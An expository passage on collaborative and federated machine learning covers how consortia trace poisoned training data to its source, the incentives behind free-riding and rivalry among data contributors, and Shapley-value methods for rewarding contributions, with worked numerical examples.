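Since prevention can fail, some systems keep enough information to find the cause afterwards. CalTrain, the enclave system by Gu and colleagues, does this after training ends. A second enclave loads the whole finished network, runs every training example through it once, and stores four items for each:

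- F, the fingerprint: the outputs of the network's next-to-last layer, scaled to a standard length
- Y, the example's label
- S, the party that supplied it
- H, a hash of the original data

The next-to-last layer holds the features that determine the network's final decision. Two images with similar fingerprints have similar features in this layer, even if a person would see no resemblance.

When a user finds a wrong prediction, the search works like this:

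1. The user runs the problem image through the model, which gives the predicted label and the image's fingerprint.
2. The database selects the training examples that carry that label.
3. It ranks them by distance from the image's fingerprint and returns the closest.
4. The investigators look up S and ask those parties to hand over the original examples.
5. They compute the hash of each example they receive and compare it with H, so a party cannot substitute a clean one.
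6. They inspect the examples for triggers and wrong labels.

The distance between fingerprints F and F′ is the ordinary straight-line one:

d = √(Σ (F_j − F′_j)²)

Suppose the lung model wrongly clears a patient whose scan has the fingerprint (0.6, 0.8). Among the training scans labelled healthy, one from hospital C has the fingerprint (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28, and one from hospital A has (1, 0), at a distance of 0.89. The investigators would ask C for its scan first because it is closer. They see only the closest few of the thousands of training scans, which is how CalTrain tries to reconcile accountability with confidentiality.

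### The face-recognition test

Gu and colleagues tested the search on a face-recognition model that other researchers had poisoned. A stamp in the bottom right corner of any photograph made the model identify the person as the actor A.J. Buckley. They computed fingerprints for the poisoned training images and for the original photographs labelled as Buckley. In a plot of the fingerprints, the poisoned training images overlapped with stamped test images and lay apart from the normal photographs.

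They then looked up the nine nearest training images for stamped photographs and present three cases:

| Stamped photograph | Nine nearest training images |
|---|---|
| Ridley Scott, film director | All poisoned |
| Eleanor Tomlinson, actress | Poisoned images, plus three mislabelled photographs of women |
| A.J. Buckley himself | All from the normal photographs, since the model's answer was correct |

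Tomlinson's case led Gu and colleagues to inspect the original dataset by hand. Of the 1,000 images labelled as Buckley, only 49.7% showed him. Another 24.3% clearly showed someone else, and the links to the remaining 26.0% no longer worked. About a third of the images they could still open were mislabelled, and no attacker had put them there. They concluded that both the poison and the mislabelled faces had caused the mistake about Tomlinson.

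That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the search shows only that the training images resemble the problem image inside the network, not that they caused the error. To prove causation, the investigators would have to retrain without the suspect images and see whether the error went away. The search also returns the nearest images whatever the cause of the error. If the lung model misses a rare disease because no hospital supplied any examples of it, the search will still list nine scans and the hospitals that sent them.

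Gu and colleagues report no detection rate, and no trial in which several contributors each supplied part of the data. The people who made their poisoned model were also not trying to fool this search. An attacker who knows the method could try to make poisoned examples whose fingerprints differ from those of the triggered inputs. The attacker could also try to cause the error through examples with a different label, which the search skips. The published cases show that the method can work, but they give little evidence of how often it would identify the right hospital.

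The arrangement also relies on participants handing over the examples on request, which Gu and colleagues assume they have agreed to in advance. The hash exposes a substitute, but it cannot recover a scan that hospital C says it has deleted. A rival could also report invented errors to see a competitor's records, so the parties need rules on who may start a search and who inspects the results. The inspector could be a neutral laboratory or a program running in another enclave.

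### Tracing without the owners

UTrace, by Rose and colleagues, identifies the party likely responsible for a model's wrong answer without requiring anyone to reveal a training record. It works on secret shares inside multi-party computation and compares gradients instead of fingerprints. A training record probably helped teach the wrong answer if it pushes the model's weights in the same direction as training on that answer would.

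The servers compare directions with the cosine similarity. For a record's gradient g and the wrong prediction's gradient h, it is

cos(g, h) = Σ g_j h_j / (‖g‖ · ‖h‖)

If h = (1, 2), a record with gradient (2, 4) scores 1 because its gradient points the same way as h, and a record with gradient (2, −1) scores 0 because its gradient is perpendicular to h. UTrace adds up these similarities over several saved stages of training, weighted by the learning rate at each stage. An owner's score is the average of its highest-scoring records, 32 in the main image tests. Averaging over all the owner's records would hide a few bad ones among thousands of good ones.

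The servers compute the gradients during training and keep a compressed form, mostly of the last layer or two. Tracing still works if the owners later delete their data or leave the project. Unlike CalTrain, this method does not depend on their cooperation, but nobody can inspect the offending records.

Rose and colleagues divided a set of small photographs among ten owners, of whom one to four were malicious. They compared UTrace with the unlearning method used by an earlier system, Camel. That method approximately removes one owner's data from the model and checks whether the error disappears. The table gives the share of malicious owners that each method accused.

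| Attack | UTrace: one bad owner | UTrace: four | Unlearning: one | Unlearning: four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger, false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% | 92.1% | 1.6% |
| Subtle changes aimed at one image, true labels | 50.0% | 0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Subtle changes that plant a trigger, true labels | 35.3% | 0.2% | 79.4% | 9.4% |
| Trigger designed to defeat unlearning | 99.8% | 90.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

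In these tests, UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of the innocent owners, while unlearning wrongly flagged up to 2.5%. UTrace works well against crude poisoning but poorly against careful poisoning, in which the labels are true and the alterations small. It ranks owners more reliably than it flags them. In the attacks aimed at a single image, the owner it ranked first was always malicious, even when no score was high enough to flag anyone.

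Even a low error rate can lead to false accusations, because most wrong predictions are ordinary mistakes. Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that about 0.1% of scores from ordinary errors would cross it. If a consortium searched 1,000 ordinary errors and scored ten owners for each, it could expect about ten false accusations. It should investigate only errors that look deliberate, or require several similar errors to point to the same owner before accusing them.

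Tracing one error over a fast local network took 44 to 48 seconds when the servers followed the protocol, and up to about 217 seconds with protection against cheating servers. Over a slow link it took from 1.75 hours to more than six hours. Preparation took much longer. For these small photographs it took 374 hours with servers that follow the protocol and 1,372 hours, or 57 days, with protection against cheating. Rose and colleagues also warn that an attacker might find poison that works indirectly, by changing the features the earlier layers extract, without resembling the wrong answer.

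### Tracing from stored updates

A federated consortium can do something similar with the updates it already exchanges. In FLForensics, Jia and colleagues' method, the server saves the joint model and every party's update in some of the rounds. After someone finds a suspicious error, it estimates how much each party's updates made the wrong answer more likely:

s_i = −Σ α_t · ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_i,t

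Here x is the misclassified input, y is the wrong label the model gave it, w_t is the joint model in round t, α_t is the learning rate and g_i,t is party i's update. For a single weight, suppose the slope of the loss is −0.5 and the learning rate is 1. If hospital C's update was 0.2, its score for that round is 0.1, so the update made the wrong answer more likely. If hospital A's update was −0.1, its score is −0.05.

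An honest party can also score highly. If the lung model wrongly outputs "healthy", a hospital with mostly healthy patients will have pushed the model towards that output throughout training. Jia and colleagues therefore compute a second score for each party, using a random input with the same label. The hospital scores highly on both inputs, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the one with the trigger. The researchers report accurate tracing on five datasets, including against attackers who knew the method, in cases where training-time defences mostly failed.

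The method clusters the parties by their scores, which works with dozens of parties but hardly with three. It also requires a server that can read and keep each party's separate updates, from which attackers can reconstruct scans. A consortium that uses secure aggregation would have no individual updates to search. As a compromise, each hospital could keep its own updates and publish only commitments to them, then open the commitments for a neutral investigator if an error came to light.

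*FLTracer* (2023) tries to identify the culprit during training. It looks for a party whose training task differs from the honest parties' tasks because it is learning a backdoor as well as the agreed job. It also looks for abrupt changes in a party's data or code, such as when an attacker takes over an honest party's computer. A party that had supplied poisoned data from the beginning would show no abrupt change, so the method would have to detect it by its unusual training task. An honest hospital with unusual patients might look similar.

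### Records of who contributed what

All these methods depend on a trustworthy record of what each party supplied. An enclave can produce one by signing a list of the hashes it received, their senders and the program that used them. The parties can check the signature later, provided nobody has stolen the signing key.

A signed record proves where data came from, not that the data is true. Allen and colleagues make this point about programs that fetch data from the web. Trusted hardware can show that a weather report came from a certain website, but not that it is raining. Similarly, hospital C could prove that a scan came from its own imaging archive. This would rule out scans invented for the project, but not a wrong diagnosis or a technician's changes to the archive.

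Some designs have no central server and let participants assess each other's contributions, which gives attackers another route. *PoCQ* (2026) describes "bad-mouthing", in which a dishonest participant gives false reports about honest ones. Rival drug makers would have a reason to do this if a bad report got a competitor removed from the project. A consortium should therefore act on evidence it can recheck, such as a hash or a repeated calculation, and not on partners' ratings.

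The methods need different things to work:

| Method | What someone must store | What it needs after an error | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTrain | Fingerprint, label, source and hash of each example | The named party's original examples | No measured error rate; closeness is not cause |
| UTrace | Secret-shared, compressed gradients | Nothing from the data owners | Misses subtle poison; slow preparation |
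| FLForensics | Each party's updates in some rounds | A server that can read them | Conflicts with secure aggregation |
| Signed contribution record | Hashes and signatures | The original data, to compare | Shows who sent a record, not whether it is right |

### What a traced party can be held to

The mildest response is to exclude the party from further training. The others then lose its honest data too, which matters in a group of three. *FedSurrogate* (2026) offers a compromise for federated learning. It finds the layers where the backdoor is concentrated, replaces those layers of the suspect's model with the most similar trusted party's, and keeps the rest. This would suit a hospital with a few bad records better than one that had cheated on purpose, because the others would not want to keep any of a deliberate cheat's contribution.

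Excluding a party does not repair the finished model or take back the copy that party already has. The remaining parties have to retrain without the bad records or remove those records' influence by a method that needs less computation. If one of the five drug makers had left, repeating the training would have taken the other four close to another month on 64 processors. They would also have had to warn anyone already relying on the poisoned model.

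The cost of retraining is the natural measure of what a guilty party should pay, but guilt is harder to prove than origin. A matching hash shows that hospital C sent a mislabelled scan, but not whether C did so on purpose, by mistake or because of an intruder on its network. The face dataset shows how many wrong labels can accumulate without malice. UTrace's score is even weaker evidence, since it is a statistical ranking with no record that a court could examine. Rose and colleagues designed for few false positives because a false accusation could have legal consequences for an innocent owner.

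The hospitals can avoid some of this by settling the questions in their contract before training. Each hospital could promise a maximum rate of labelling errors, which a neutral expert would check on a random sample. If it exceeded that rate, it could pay a capped share of the retraining cost, whatever the reason. The contract could reserve heavier penalties for proven intent. It should also require each hospital to keep its training scans for a fixed period and treat an unexplained refusal to produce one as a breach. Because privacy law may give patients the right to have their scans deleted, the contract has to define acceptable explanations, such as a dated deletion request that an outside auditor can confirm.

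## Free-riding and rivalry when everyone receives the same model

In the basic arrangement, a hospital that supplies a few good scans and keeps the rest at home still receives the full model. Economists call it free-riding when a partner takes the joint model but contributes little or nothing. Withholding good scans, unlike supplying bad ones, leaves nothing to trace. Partners who compete with each other have a further reason to hold back, because every useful record they contribute also improves a rival's model.

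### Four parties and one shared model

In *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) assume that accuracy rises with the total number of data points, with diminishing returns. Each party incurs a fixed cost for every point it supplies and tries to maximize accuracy minus its total cost.

Suppose a model trained on m points has an accuracy of 1 − 1/√m, and each point costs 0.0005, so that 20 points cost as much as one percentage point of accuracy is worth. An extra point raises accuracy by about 1/(2m^(3/2)), the slope of the curve. A party working alone adds points until that gain equals the cost:

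1/(2m^(3/2)) = 0.0005, so m^(3/2) = 1,000 and m = 100

Its model has an accuracy of 0.90. The data cost 0.05, which leaves 0.85.

When four such parties pool their data and all receive the joint model, accuracy depends on the total, M, but each party still compares the cost of a point with the gain to its own copy of the model. The equation is the same, with M in place of m. Once the total reaches 100, nobody gains by adding another point, so the four parties together supply only as much as one did alone. If they split the work equally, each supplies 25 points and is left with about 0.888, which saves them money but doesn't improve the model.

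Each point improves four copies of the model, so the group as a whole should keep going until four times the gain equals the cost:

4/(2M^(3/2)) = 0.0005, so M^(3/2) = 4,000 and M ≈ 252

Each party supplies 63 points, which gives an accuracy of 0.937, or about 0.906 after costs. But a party that promises 63 points and supplies none saves 0.0315, while its model's accuracy falls only from 0.937 to 0.927.

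When costs differ, only the party with the lowest cost contributes. Suppose a data point costs hospital A 0.0005 and the others 0.0006. Alone, the others would stop at about 89 points. Hospital A will bring the total to 100 whatever they do, and at 100 another point is worth less than 0.0006 to them, so they supply nothing. Pooling would help most when a task costs too much for any party alone, but according to Karimireddy and colleagues, nobody supplies data for the joint model in that case either.

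### What a point costs when the data already exists

Karimireddy and colleagues' main example is self-driving cars, where someone has to drive to collect each data point. Hospital A, by contrast, already has its 5,000 scans. To contribute them, it still has to clean and label them, take on legal risk, accept the chance that the model or the updates leak something about a patient, and lose some of its advantage if its partners improve.

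Some costs of joining hardly depend on the number of records. Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, list computing, networking, compliance and infrastructure among the costs that hospitals and companies face. A legal review or a software installation costs about the same for 500 scans as for 5,000. These costs affect whether a hospital joins, but once it has paid them, adding another thousand scans may cost almost nothing. The four-party example therefore probably exaggerates how much existing data the parties would withhold.

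Some drawbacks of contributing data grow with each record, and these are likely to be greatest for the most useful records, such as scans of rare diseases or structures from a current drug project. A party may therefore contribute thousands of routine records and withhold the few that its partners joined to get.

A party can also free-ride by skipping training and sending an invented update that looks real. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) deals with participants who train honestly for some rounds and then stop, so that their earlier updates disguise the change. Its method checks every round, and it scored at least 0.90 out of 1 in 39 of 40 main test settings on F1, which counts both missed cheats and false alarms. This kind of check is unlikely to catch a hospital that trains properly on only a third of its scans, because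 the updates it sends are genuine.

### Tying the model to the contribution

Karimireddy and colleagues' remedy, accuracy shaping, makes the quality of the model a party receives depend on how much data it supplies. No money changes hands. The rule for each party has three parts:

1. Up to the amount that the party would collect alone, it receives only the model its own data would produce.
2. For each point beyond that, the accuracy of its model rises by slightly more than the point costs.
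3. When this accuracy reaches that of a model trained on everyone's data, the party receives the joint model, and further points bring only the usual small gain.

In the example, the parties reach the third stage when

0.90 + 0.0005 × (m − 100) = 1 − 1/√(4m)

which gives about 235 points each.

The proof follows the three stages. Below 100 points, a party's own data is worth more than it costs, so the party keeps adding data. Between 100 and 235, the rule gives the party slightly more value than each point costs, so it continues. Beyond 235, each point costs more than it is worth to the party, so it stops. No rule could collect more data from a party, because a party asked for more would do better alone and leave. When everyone follows these incentives, nobody receives a worse model.

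| Arrangement | Points per party | Total used for each model | Accuracy | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each party works alone | 100 | 100 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| Shared model, each party chooses freely | 25, if split equally | 100 | 0.900 | 0.888 |
| Best for the four together | 63 | 252 | 0.937 | 0.906 |
| Accuracy shaping | 235 | 940 | 0.967 | 0.850 |

Accuracy shaping produces the best model but leaves the parties no better off than if they had worked alone, and worse off than under free-riding. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that the whole benefit goes to the people who use the model. This would suit their example of a government that wants car makers to pool driving data for road safety. A consortium that writes its own rules would do better to require 63 points from each party and give anyone who supplies less only a model trained on its own data. A party that fell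 short would then get at most 0.85 instead of 0.906.

Both rules require someone to know the accuracy curve and each party's costs. If only a party itself knows whether its cost is high or low, a low-cost party can pretend to be a high-cost one. To prevent this, Karimireddy and colleagues' adjusted rule gives high-cost parties a worse model than the joint one, even though they have done nothing wrong, and it may also let low-cost parties keep some of the gain.

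The rules also assume that every data point is genuine and equally useful. Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, note that if rewards depend on dataset size, a party can copy its records to earn more. They propose scoring contributions on test data that the parties never see, and prove that honest submission is then a party's best choice as long as the others are honest. The proof applies only to Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to possible parameter values, and requires a trusted mediator to hold the test data.

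Under federated averaging, a party could escape either rule by dropping out near the end and keeping the latest joint model. An enclave that releases nothing until training ends would prevent this.

### Who joins and who stays out

So far, all parties have had the same kind of data. When hospitals have different kinds of patients, one may refuse to join even if its data costs nothing to share, because the joint model may work less well for its patients than its own model.

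Donahue and Kleinberg (2020), in *Model-sharing Games*, work out when data owners benefit from sharing a model for simple tasks such as estimating an average. Suppose three hospitals each estimate the average recovery time of their own patients. Recovery times have a variance of 10 within each hospital, and the hospitals' true averages have a variance of 1. Each hospital has five patients, so its expected squared error when working alone is 10/5 = 2. Pooling their estimates reduces the error from having few patients to 10/15 = 0.67, but adds 0.67 because the hospitals' true averages differ. The total of 1.33 is below 2, so all three join.

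With 25 patients each, a hospital working alone has an error of 0.4. Pooling reduces that to 0.13 but again adds 0.67, for a total of 0.8, so all three hospitals stay alone. Pooling stops being better than working alone at ten patients each, which is the ratio of the two variances. If the parties differ, pooling therefore becomes less attractive as they gather more data.

Now give hospitals A and B five patients each and hospital C 25:

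| Who pools | Error for A | Error for B | Error for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 2 | 1.72 | 0.39 |
| All three | 1.55 | 1.55 | 0.41 |

C would like to pool with one small hospital, but B would rather pool with A. If all three pool, C's patients make up most of the average, so the resulting model suits A and B less well, and C also does slightly worse than it would alone. The only stable outcome is for A and B to pool without C.

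Adjusting the model to each party makes it easier to keep everyone in the collaboration. In another of Donahue and Kleinberg's examples, three small parties have 30 records each and a large one has 300. If each party can mix the joint model with its own, all four do better together than alone, but the three small parties would do slightly better still without the large one. If each party can choose how much weight to give every other party's model, everyone does best when all four take part. The second method needs the parties' separate models, which secure aggregation hides.

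One party's departure can also lead others to leave. *Collaboration Equilibrium in Federated Learning* (2021) describes a case in which departures continue until no collaboration remains, and argues that a party's best partners are probably only some of the group.

Yashwanth and colleagues try to prevent departures during training. Each party compares the joint model with its own on held-out records and takes part only if the joint one is better. It also estimates how accurate the joint model would be on its data if its update had more or less weight, and sends the server this estimate and the lowest accuracy it will accept. The server then looks for update weights that meet every party's minimum. Yashwanth and colleagues report that more parties stay and that the joint model improves, but they assume that parties report honestly. A party that overstated its minimum might pull the joint model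 towards its own patients.

Stability can also concern how much each member contributes. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2021), in *One for One, or All for All*, call an arrangement stable if no party would want to reduce its contribution while the others keep theirs the same, and envy-free if no party would want to swap contributions with another. In their model, each party contributes as little as it can while still reaching a target. Maleki, Raghavan and Yousefian (2026), in *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation*, point out that a stable arrangement may not exist under these conditions.

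Maleki and colleagues instead let each party weigh benefit against cost and adjust the amount of data it uses in every round. Under their assumptions these amounts settle, and the joint model remained competitive in tests on digits and small photographs. But the amounts can end up too low, as in the earlier example, where the four parties settle at 100 points in total although 252 would be better for all of them.

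### When the partners are rivals

Companies that serve the same customers have the most useful data for each other and the most to lose by sharing it. *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets* (2026) explains that these companies have nearly the same prediction problems, but their market shares depend on relative performance, so a company can get a better model and still lose customers if its rival's model improves more.

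Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, calculate when two rivals would share all their data. In their running example, taxi companies use trip data to schedule drivers, and a better model lowers the cost per kilometre. This cost is a + b/n^β, where n is the number of records and a is the cost with a perfect model. A smaller β means a harder learning task. The parameter γ measures how similar customers consider the two services, from 0 for unrelated to close to 1 for nearly identical.

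Let k₁ and k₂ be the firms' costs when they work alone, and k the cost with the pooled data. If the firms compete by choosing how much to supply, firm 1 gains from sharing when

(2 − γ)(k₁ − k) > γ(k₂ − k₁)

The left side reflects the saving from a better model. The right side reflects firm 1's present cost advantage over firm 2, which sharing would erase. If the firms compete on price, 2 − γ becomes 2 − γ − γ², so sharing is less attractive. The firm with less data has no advantage to lose and always gains. With β = 1, the condition gives these limits for the larger firm:

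| Records held by the two firms | Larger firm shares if γ is below (competing on quantity) | Larger firm shares if γ is below (competing on price) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 1 | 1 |
| 600 and 400 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| 800 and 200 | 0.125 | 0.124 |

Firms are more likely to share data when the task is harder, because each extra record is then worth more. In simulations with three or four firms, Tsoy and Konstantinov again found larger coalitions when the products differed more or the task was harder.

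Firms can also share part of their data. When the two firms bargain over the amounts, the smaller one shares all its data and the larger one only a fraction. With 800 and 200 records, a γ of 0.8 and a β of 1, the paper's approximate formula has the larger firm give about 16 records in return for 200. The smaller firm agrees because it gains more from the 16 records than it loses from its rival's improvement.

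Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, find a way to exchange data that leaves no firm worse off when companies compete on the quality of their models. Suppose firm A's recommendations satisfy 40% of its visitors and firm B's satisfy 30%, and a model trained on both firms' data would satisfy 44%. Firm A receives all of B's data and reaches 44%, while firm B receives just enough of A's data to reach 33%. Both satisfaction rates rise by a tenth, so customers have no new reason to switch, and both firms make more sales.

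A test of the scheme on Expedia hotel bookings split 20,000 records among two to ten simulated firms. Profits rose by 8% to 68%, with the largest gains when the prediction task was hard and the firms held similar amounts of data. A firm could gain at most 0.04% by declaring less data than it had, or 1.4% if another firm did the same. The scheme requires a trusted party to hold the pooled data and hand out portions. It also assumes that the firms differ only in how much data they have, which poorly describes drug makers working on different proteins.

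Tsoy and Konstantinov's bargain and this exchange both give the firms different amounts of data. If the firms all receive the same joint model instead, the firm with the most data has the strongest reason to refuse to take part.

### Misleading updates

A rival that joins can try to worsen its partners' models as well as withhold its own contribution. *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization* (Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues, 2023) studies firms that want a good model for themselves and less accurate ones for their partners. Such firms have no interest in planting backdoors.

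Suppose three companies estimate an average together, and their own data gives 10, 11 and 12. If all three report honestly, the joint answer is 11. If the third company reports 18 instead of 12, the server announces 13. The third company knows that it added 6, which raised the average by 2, so it subtracts 2 and gets the correct 11, while the other two are left with 13. As long as the others give any weight to the joint answer, each company gains by distorting its report further. Dorner and colleagues prove that no equilibrium exists in which all the distortions stay finite.

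Their remedy is to have each company pay K times the squared distance between its report and the average, and receive an equal share of what every other company pays. In the example, the squared distances from the average of 13 are 9, 4 and 25. The third company pays 25K and receives 6.5K, so it loses 18.5K, while the other two gain 5.5K and 13K. The net payments always add up to zero. If everyone is honest, each company's expected net payment is also zero, although it may pay or receive a little in a given round.

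With N companies, honesty is an equilibrium if K is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), which is 1/3 for three companies. With two companies, no value of K works, because both reports are always equally far from their average, so the payments cancel out.

For training over many rounds, they prove that large enough payments keep distortion below any chosen level, but only for simple loss functions and for noise that each company fixes in advance. They also simulated training neural networks on handwritten characters and on tweets, with a third of the participants adding noise to their updates. When the payments were large enough, these participants did best by adding almost no noise.

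The payments could be unfair to a company with unusual data. Its honest updates lie far from the average, so it pays more. The expected payment is zero only before anyone knows whose data is unusual. The server also has to see every update to measure its distance from the average, so the method does not work with ordinary secure aggregation.

Companies that can't agree on payments could have the server send a noisier answer to any company whose report looks suspicious. Dorner and colleagues' original theorem about this version was wrong, because a company that ignores the server's answer loses nothing when it gets noisier and so can distort its reports without limit. They discovered the error when they used a language model to help formalise the results in the proof checker Lean. The corrected theorem assumes that every company relies on the joint answer to some extent, so it doesn't cover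 a rival that joins only to do damage.

*Collaborative Mean Estimation Among Heterogeneous Strategic Agents* (Clinton, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies parties that may skip collecting data or make it up. It presents rules under which everyone benefits at an equilibrium, but it also proves that no useful set of rules can guarantee, whatever the other parties do, that honest reporting is a party's best choice or that the party gains. A careful party therefore still needs some reason to trust its partners.

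### What contracts and repeated projects change

These models mostly describe a single project in which each party decides for itself how much to supply. The five drug makers who tuned OpenFold3 had contracts and common quality thresholds. In the four-party example, a contract requiring 63 points from each party would solve the problem if the others could detect a breach.

The prospect of another project also discourages withholding. A party that withholds its 63 points gains about 0.022 once, but if the others then exclude it, it has to work alone and loses about 0.056 in each later project. A 40% chance of one more project is enough to make the expected loss larger than the gain. Several of the five companies moved on to a second project together, so a reputation for withholding could have hurt any of them.

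Drug makers may also be weaker rivals than they seem. If a better structure model helps each company with its own targets, the resulting drugs may not compete much, and Tsoy and Konstantinov expect companies to share data when their products compete little. This might change for a model trained on data about one disease that several of the companies are trying to treat.

However, people can study only the consortia that formed. Others may never start, as could happen with the two banks that wanted to detect money laundering together but did not trust each other. The number of structures that the drug makers contributed also doesn't show whether a company kept its best ones back. To detect this, an auditor would need access to both the company's full archive and the list of records used in training. The contract could let each company exclude live projects if it tells its partners roughly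 how many structures it has left out.

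## Measuring contributions and giving unequal rewards

A party that will receive the joint model regardless of what it supplies has a reason to withhold data. A consortium can respond by rewarding each party according to its contribution, which requires quantifying the value of each party's data and finding something to give as a reward.

### What counts as fair

People use "fair" in three senses here. Equal rewards means that every party receives the same model. Equal accuracy means that the model works about as well for one party's patients as for another's, so training gives extra weight to the party the model serves worst. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* (Lyu, Xu and Wang, 2020) defines collaborative fairness as giving better models to parties that contribute more.

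These aims conflict. Suppose the joint lung model is right for 92% of hospital A's patients and 84% of hospital C's. Equal rewards would leave this gap unchanged. Equal accuracy would narrow it, perhaps by making the model worse for A. Collaborative fairness could widen it, because C would get a weaker model if it had contributed less.

Forcing the parties' models to be equally accurate can make them much less accurate on average. In *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021) tested a method that aims for equal accuracy on ten parties that held very unequal numbers of handwritten digits. The parties' models averaged 27% accuracy, against 92% for federated averaging and 88% when each party trained alone. Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but the loss is too large to ignore.

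Lyu and colleagues score collaborative fairness by the correlation between the accuracy each party reaches alone and the accuracy of the model it ends up with. A correlation of 1 means that rewards rise exactly in step with contributions. The correlation is undefined when all parties receive the same model, so for comparison they ran federated averaging so that the parties ended up with very slightly different models. Federated averaging scored 0.03, −0.50 and 0.60 for 5, 10 and 20 parties, which is mostly noise. The measure also treats the accuracy a party reaches alone as its contribution, which can be badly wrong.

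### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better measure in 1953. It averages what a party adds over all the orders in which the parties could have joined:

φ_i = (1/n!) · Σ_π [v(S_π,i ∪ {i}) − v(S_π,i)]

Here n is the number of parties, π runs over the n! possible orders, S_π,i is the group that joined before party i in that order, and v is the value of a model trained on a group's data.

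Suppose three hospitals, A, B and C, start from a public model and measure value as percentage points of accuracy gained. Training alone, A and B each gain 6 points and C gains 2. A and B have similar patients, so together they gain only 8. C's patients are different, so A and C together gain 10, as do B and C. All three together gain 12.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
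| A, B, C | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C, A, B | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| C, B, A | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 3.33 |

C's small but different dataset earns 3.33 points, more than the 2 it is worth alone. Simpler methods can undervalue a hospital's contribution. Scoring each hospital by what it achieves alone gives A, B and C 6, 6 and 2 points, which ignores how much C helps the others. Leave-one-out, which scores each hospital by how much the group would lose without it, gives 2, 2 and 4. This undervalues A and B because each can stand in for the other.

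Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, note that the Shapley value is the only rule for dividing credit that meets four conditions at once. The shares add up to the whole, equal contributors get equal shares, a party that adds nothing gets nothing, and a party's scores on two tasks add up to its score on the two combined. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, doubt that the last condition is very meaningful in federated learning, where each update builds on earlier ones. Without it, other rules could also qualify as fair.

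### Paying with a model

If the 12 points were money, A would get 4.33 and would do better to stay alone with its 6. But a model can be copied at no cost, so A can have all 12 points without taking anything from C. Sim, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards*, built a payment rule on this fact. Party i receives a model of value

r_i = (φ_i / φ_max)^ρ × v_N

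where φ_max is the largest Shapley value, v_N is the value of the model trained on everyone's data, and the parties choose ρ between 0 and 1. A and B have the largest Shapley value, so they always receive the full 12. C's reward depends on ρ:

| ρ | Value of C's model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.7 |
| Approaching 0 | 12 |

When ρ is above 0, the rule gives at least one party the joint model and gives nobody a better one. It also gives nothing to a party with useless data, equally good models to parties that contribute equally, and a better model to a party that contributes more than another. A party that improves its data also improves its reward. When ρ is 0, everybody gets the same model regardless of contribution.

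The rule should also leave each party at least as well off as it would be alone, which sometimes requires a lower ρ. In Sim and colleagues' example, two parties are worth 7 and 5 alone and 8 together, so their Shapley values are 5 and 3. At ρ = 1, the second party would receive 8 × 3/5 = 4.8, less than the 5 it has alone. With a ρ of 0.92 or less, it receives at least 5.

A still lower ρ may be necessary to stop a subgroup from leaving. In the hospitals' case, ρ = 1 is low enough. C would gain by leaving with A, since the two could build a model worth 10 and C is getting 9.2, but A would lose because it is getting 12.

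To make the weaker model, a trusted central party collects all the data and adds random noise to the answers in the other parties' records. It leaves C's own answers clean, so C can't improve its model by training on its own data again. C would get the full model with no noise and learn nothing from its partners with unlimited noise. The central party searches for the amount of noise that gives C's model exactly the value the formula sets.

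Sim and colleagues measure the value of data by information gain, which is how much the data reduces uncertainty about the model's parameters. This avoids arguments over test data. But under their assumptions, a party's data is never worth more to a larger group than to a smaller one, so hospital C's scans couldn't be worth 2 alone and 4 alongside A's, as they could if value were measured by accuracy.

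A higher value also doesn't guarantee better predictions. In tests with three parties on diabetes and house-price records, the model a party received predicted worse than the party's own model about 15% of the time. The tests used Bayesian regression, and the one neural network tested had only its last layer retrained. The same method may not produce a lung model of a chosen quality.

Filter, Möller and Özçep (2025), in *A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning*, propose counting proportional gains instead of absolute ones. They argue that raising a weak model from 10% to 20% matters more than raising a strong one from 90% to 92%. They mistakenly add that the ordinary Shapley value rewards the second improvement more, although 10 points is a larger gain than 2. Their rule would also lower hospital C's reward, from 9.2 to 5.9 at ρ = 1, because A raises the model's value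 from 2 to 10 when it joins C and gets credit for multiplying it by five.

### Holding back part of each update

In federated learning, the server can create unequal models during training by sending some parties less of each combined update. Lyu and colleagues' method works like this in every round:

1. Each party trains on its own data and uploads its update, or only the largest tenth of it.
2. The server tests each party's update on a validation set, a collection of records kept out of training.
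3. It converts the test results into reputations with a function that exaggerates differences, and averages them with the reputations from earlier rounds.
4. It expels any party whose reputation has fallen below a threshold.
5. It sends each remaining party a share of the combined update, largest changes first, in proportion to the party's reputation and the size of its dataset.

If A's and B's updates reached 90% accuracy on the validation set and C's reached 60%, C would receive about half as many changes as A, before any adjustment for size. The adjustment relies on the sizes the parties report, which they can exaggerate.

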